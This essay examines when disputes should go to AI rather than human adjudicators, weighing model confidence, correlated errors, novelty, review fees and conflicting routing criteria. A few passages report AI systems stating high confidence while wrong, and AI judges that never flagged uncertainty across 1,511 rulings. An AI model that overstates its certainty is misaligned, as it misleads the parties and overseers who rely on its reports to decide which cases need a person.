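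Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, found a similar trade-off in data from 102,721 American civil cases. Their program forecast after each filing whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, and was right 61% of the time. When it gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability, it was right 95–97% of the time, but it did so at only about one filing in twenty. Longer-lasting cases were already harder to forecast at the first filing, and further documents did not make the forecasts more certain on average. This suggests that a tribunal could identify many difficult cases early. Difficult cases are not necessarily new, though, because the outcome may depend on something only the parties know or on whether they choose to settle.

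### Why a confident model can miss a new case

A system can limit its error rate by testing itself on cases whose answers are known. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes one method, which measures how often the model errs at each level of uncertainty, allows for chance in the sample, and accepts as many answers as it can while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit. The limit holds only if future cases resemble the test cases, so it may not hold for a novel case.

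Suppose a system has learned from 2,000 disputes about wrong hotel bookings, and the hotel was at fault in almost all of them. It may be 95% confident that the hotel in Portland, Maine, should refund the guest, because the case closely resembles the others. But this case is different because the guest's own agent misread the order. That fact may not have affected any earlier result, in which case the system has learned to give it no weight.

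Language models also tend to answer when they should abstain. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that extra training in reasoning made models worse at abstaining in the tests of *AbstentionBench* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tests abstention in law by asking models which of several holdings a court gave, sometimes with the right one missing from the list. When it is missing, a model that guesses cites the wrong holding. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), the AI judges on a panel could report that they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

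Broad legal standards, such as "professional quality" in the bakery's contract, make confidence still harder to use. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) found a model's stated confidence so polarised that a regulator could not read it as a probability without statistical correction. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested language models on judging prose without a reference answer, and all of them reported high confidence while doing little better than chance.

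An institution can test for the problem before it relies on the system's confidence. *PhantomBench* found that a model's behaviour on made-up concepts predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. A tribunal could therefore write test disputes about an invented type of contract and count how often the system flags them.

Sending uncertain cases to people can also affect some groups more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that in criminal sentencing, models may be less certain about women and people from racialised communities because the training data under-represents them. Judges would then decide more of these defendants' cases without the model, which could help or harm the defendants depending on how good the judges' decisions are. A tribunal should therefore treat human review as part of the system whose reliability needs testing, as *READY or Not* (2026) does.

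### Disagreement between models

A tribunal could instead give the case to two models and call in a person if they disagree. Disagreement would expose 90% of the first model's rulings for the wrong party if the second model repeated 10% of them, but only 30% if it repeated 70%.

Models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors, but comparing their answers may reveal a smaller share of those that remain.

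Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors.

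Disagreement between systems may still be informative if they use different information. Lera and colleagues compared a program that used only basic facts about a case with one that also used the text of the filings, similar earlier cases, and the records of judges and lawyers. The two disagreed on 3% of filings in the most predictable group and 45% in the least predictable. In *Thumb on the scale*, by contrast, the spread of opinion within the panel was almost uncorrelated (0.02) with whether its ruling flipped. If panel members differ by the same amount in every case, their disagreement can't be used to identify the hard ones.

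### Earlier cases and the parties' own knowledge

Searching for similar earlier cases tests for novelty more directly. In Lera and colleagues' data, the results of the most similar earlier cases were the best predictor of a case's outcome, so a case without close predecessors lacks the strongest evidence for predicting its outcome.

But a case can closely resemble hundreds of earlier ones and still be new because the law has changed. One of Manrique and colleagues' questions concerned a 2024 judgment of Colombia's Constitutional Court on job security, and 14 of the 15 models got it wrong, probably because their training data predated it. A search for similar cases might make such an error worse by finding many older rulings that support the old answer. The tribunal would also have to keep a list of recent judgments and statutes and send any case they affect to a person until the system includes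 them.

A party may know what makes a case unusual when no program can detect it, and German tax returns include a free-text field for such information. The hotel could write, "We supplied exactly the room the agent booked." Parties who flag a case should have to give a reason like this one, because those who wanted a person to decide for some other reason would tick a box marked only "unusual case". The tribunal can then check whether any earlier ruling deals with the stated fact.

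None of these signals is reliable alone, but they fail for different reasons, so it makes sense to send a case to a person when any one of them flags it. A model that gives the unusual fact no weight may still be confident, and a second model may agree with it, while the hotel knows exactly what happened. If each of the four signals flags 5% of cases and they rarely overlap, almost 20% of cases will go to people, so the tribunal must check how many flagged cases turn out to be new.

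### Why a precedent is worth more than the sum in dispute

The Portland booking cost $250, which is below even the lower limits for new cases. If only that sum is at stake, AI should decide the dispute. But if later arbitrators will follow the ruling in 19 similar disputes, the total at stake is $5,000, and human-only becomes the cheapest mode.

The parties can't be expected to pay for a person to settle new questions. Shavell (2010) notes that a party who appeals may gain nothing from new law that matters to society. The small business that booked the hotel has no reason to spend $400 to recover $250 when the ruling will mostly help strangers. An institution that wants a person to decide such cases should fund this itself, perhaps from a small charge on every case.

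### When a request is worth its fee

A party who has lost before an AI adjudicator may ask for a person. Let *q* be the probability, in the party's view, that the AI erred, *r* the probability that a person would correct such an error, *V* the sum in dispute and *F* the fee. The request is worth making when

*q* × *r* × *V* > *F*.

Suppose *r* is 60% and the fee is $50. In a $1,000 dispute, the party needs to believe there is more than an 8.3% chance that the AI erred. In a $100 dispute, the threshold is 83%, so a fixed fee excludes almost everyone with a small claim.

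Refunding the fee after a successful request changes the condition to *q* > *F*/(*r*(*V* + *F*)), which lowers the thresholds to about 7.9% and 56%. The refund makes a large difference to the person with $100 at stake, but they must still have the $50 and be willing to risk it.

In the $1,000 dispute, if the AI errs in 8% of cases, the refund gives a loser who knows only that average a slight reason to request a review. If 1,000 such losers did so at $400 a review, the reviews would cost $400,000 and correct 48 errors worth $48,000 in total.

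Good reasons for the decision would help more than a higher fee, because without them developers know only how often the AI errs on average. A developer who reads that the AI took "9/3" to mean 3 September can be almost certain of an error, and one who finds every date correct can see that a request is pointless.

A fee could also rise with the sum in dispute. Stone sets the fee for filing a small ADRP dispute at 10% of the deal's value, with a minimum of $1, and refunds it to the winner. If a tribunal charged for human review on the same terms, a party would need to see about a 15% chance of an error in both the $100 and the $1,000 dispute. For a party with new evidence, who would get half the fee back even after losing, that figure would be about 8%.

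Requests are useful to an institution because losers know things about their cases that it doesn't. Shavell (1995) argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that this lets appeals reduce mistakes at low cost, since the higher tribunal hears only the cases that disappointed parties select. Schwartz replies that making the first tribunal more accurate might be better. Suppose AI gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong and the losers in 30 of those ask for a person. If human review corrects 60% of these errors, it fixes 18. Reducing the AI's error rate from 8% to 6% would prevent 20, including some that harm people who would never ask.

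In the model of *Appeals Adjudicator Incentives* (2024), the threat of an appeal also leads adjudicators to decide well the first time. Software has no career at stake, so the incentive has to apply to the company that runs it. Making that company pay for every successful appeal would give it a reason to find the cause of the error.

### Tactical requests and parties who never ask

Some parties will ask for a human reviewer even when they know the AI was right, because the reviewer might wrongly reverse the ruling. If review costs $50 and reviewers wrongly reverse 5% of correct rulings, the losing party gains on average by asking for review in any dispute over more than $1,000. The remedy is to have reviewers change a ruling only when they can identify a mistake in it, but this could also make them too deferential to the AI.

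Others will request a review to delay payment. At 8% annual interest, postponing a $10,000 payment by three months is worth $200, four times the fee. The tribunal could require the loser to deposit the money with a neutral holder before the review starts, and add interest if the request fails. Someone who can't afford the deposit would need an exemption.

The opposite problem arises when a party has a good reason to ask but doesn't know it. The Michigan claimants whose wages the agency had averaged would have had a *q* close to 100% if they had understood the method. Explaining decisions plainly and making the first request free would help parties who read the decision. For those who don't, the institution has to check some uncontested decisions itself.

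When an AI agent made the deal, its principal may learn of a dispute too late to make a request. A standing instruction would help. The bakery owner could tell her agent to accept only contracts that let her have a person decide any dispute worth more than $200. This protects her only if the agent checks the terms, and some sellers will refuse to include that one.

### Whether one side can choose for both

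If either party can insist on a human adjudicator, the other has to wait and perhaps pay. If both must agree to one, the party who benefits from the machine can refuse. The fairest compromise is to let either party request a human if that party covers the extra cost and any money owed is secure. The web developer could then pay $400 for a human adjudicator, and the bakery owner would wait longer but could still afford her claim. A party who could not pay would need help with the cost, or only richer parties would have the choice.

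A request to replace a person with AI should require both sides to agree after the dispute has arisen, because the other side may value a human decision even if the machine is more accurate. Under this rule, a party who owes money can refuse in order to make the claim too expensive to pursue. A tribunal could address this by making AI the default for small sums, so that the party who wants a person has to request one and pay for it.

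When a public agency decides about an individual, only the individual should be able to choose between AI and human adjudication, because the agency already made its choice when it installed the system.

### When the criteria conflict

| Dispute | Value alone | Novelty alone | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 hotel booking, new legal question, no request | AI | Person | AI |
| $50,000 in unpaid invoices, familiar question, both sides want AI | Person | AI | AI |
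| $300 rent deposit, familiar question, tenant wants a person | AI | AI | Person |

Putting value first lets everyone predict the mode and lets the institution plan how many adjudicators it needs. A claimant can manipulate the rule by inflating a claim to get a human adjudicator or splitting it to avoid one, but a tribunal can detect that more easily than a false claim of novelty. The drawback is that low-value cases with wide effects never reach a person.

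The case for putting novelty first is that a ruling on a new question affects people who had no say in it. Two companies may be content with a quick answer from AI, but the ruling would also affect later parties. The institution can respect both interests by letting the companies have their AI ruling but giving it no authority in other cases. Novelty would then override the parties' wishes only when the institution wants a precedent.

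Putting the parties' requests first respects the people who must live with the result. The companies with the $50,000 dispute can judge whether a human ruling is worth the money, and the institution has little reason to overrule them. This argument is much weaker when one side drafted the contract or a party did not understand the choice. A joint request for AI should therefore override the value limit only if both sides made it after the dispute arose.

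Sending a case to a person whenever it meets any one criterion avoids conflicts between the criteria but uses more of people's time. If value, novelty and requests each select 10% of cases independently, about 27% of cases go to people. An institution with enough adjudicators for only 15% has to rank the criteria.

The institution could rank cases by the losses a person would prevent. If 100 later bookings would follow the hotel ruling, having a person decide that case instead of AI would save about $4,300 on average. The saving would be $1,500 for the invoices and $9 for the tenant's case. Under this ranking, the tenant would never get a person, however much the $300 mattered to her. If the institution promises a human decision on request, it has to reserve adjudicators for those requests and rank only the remaining cases by expected savings.
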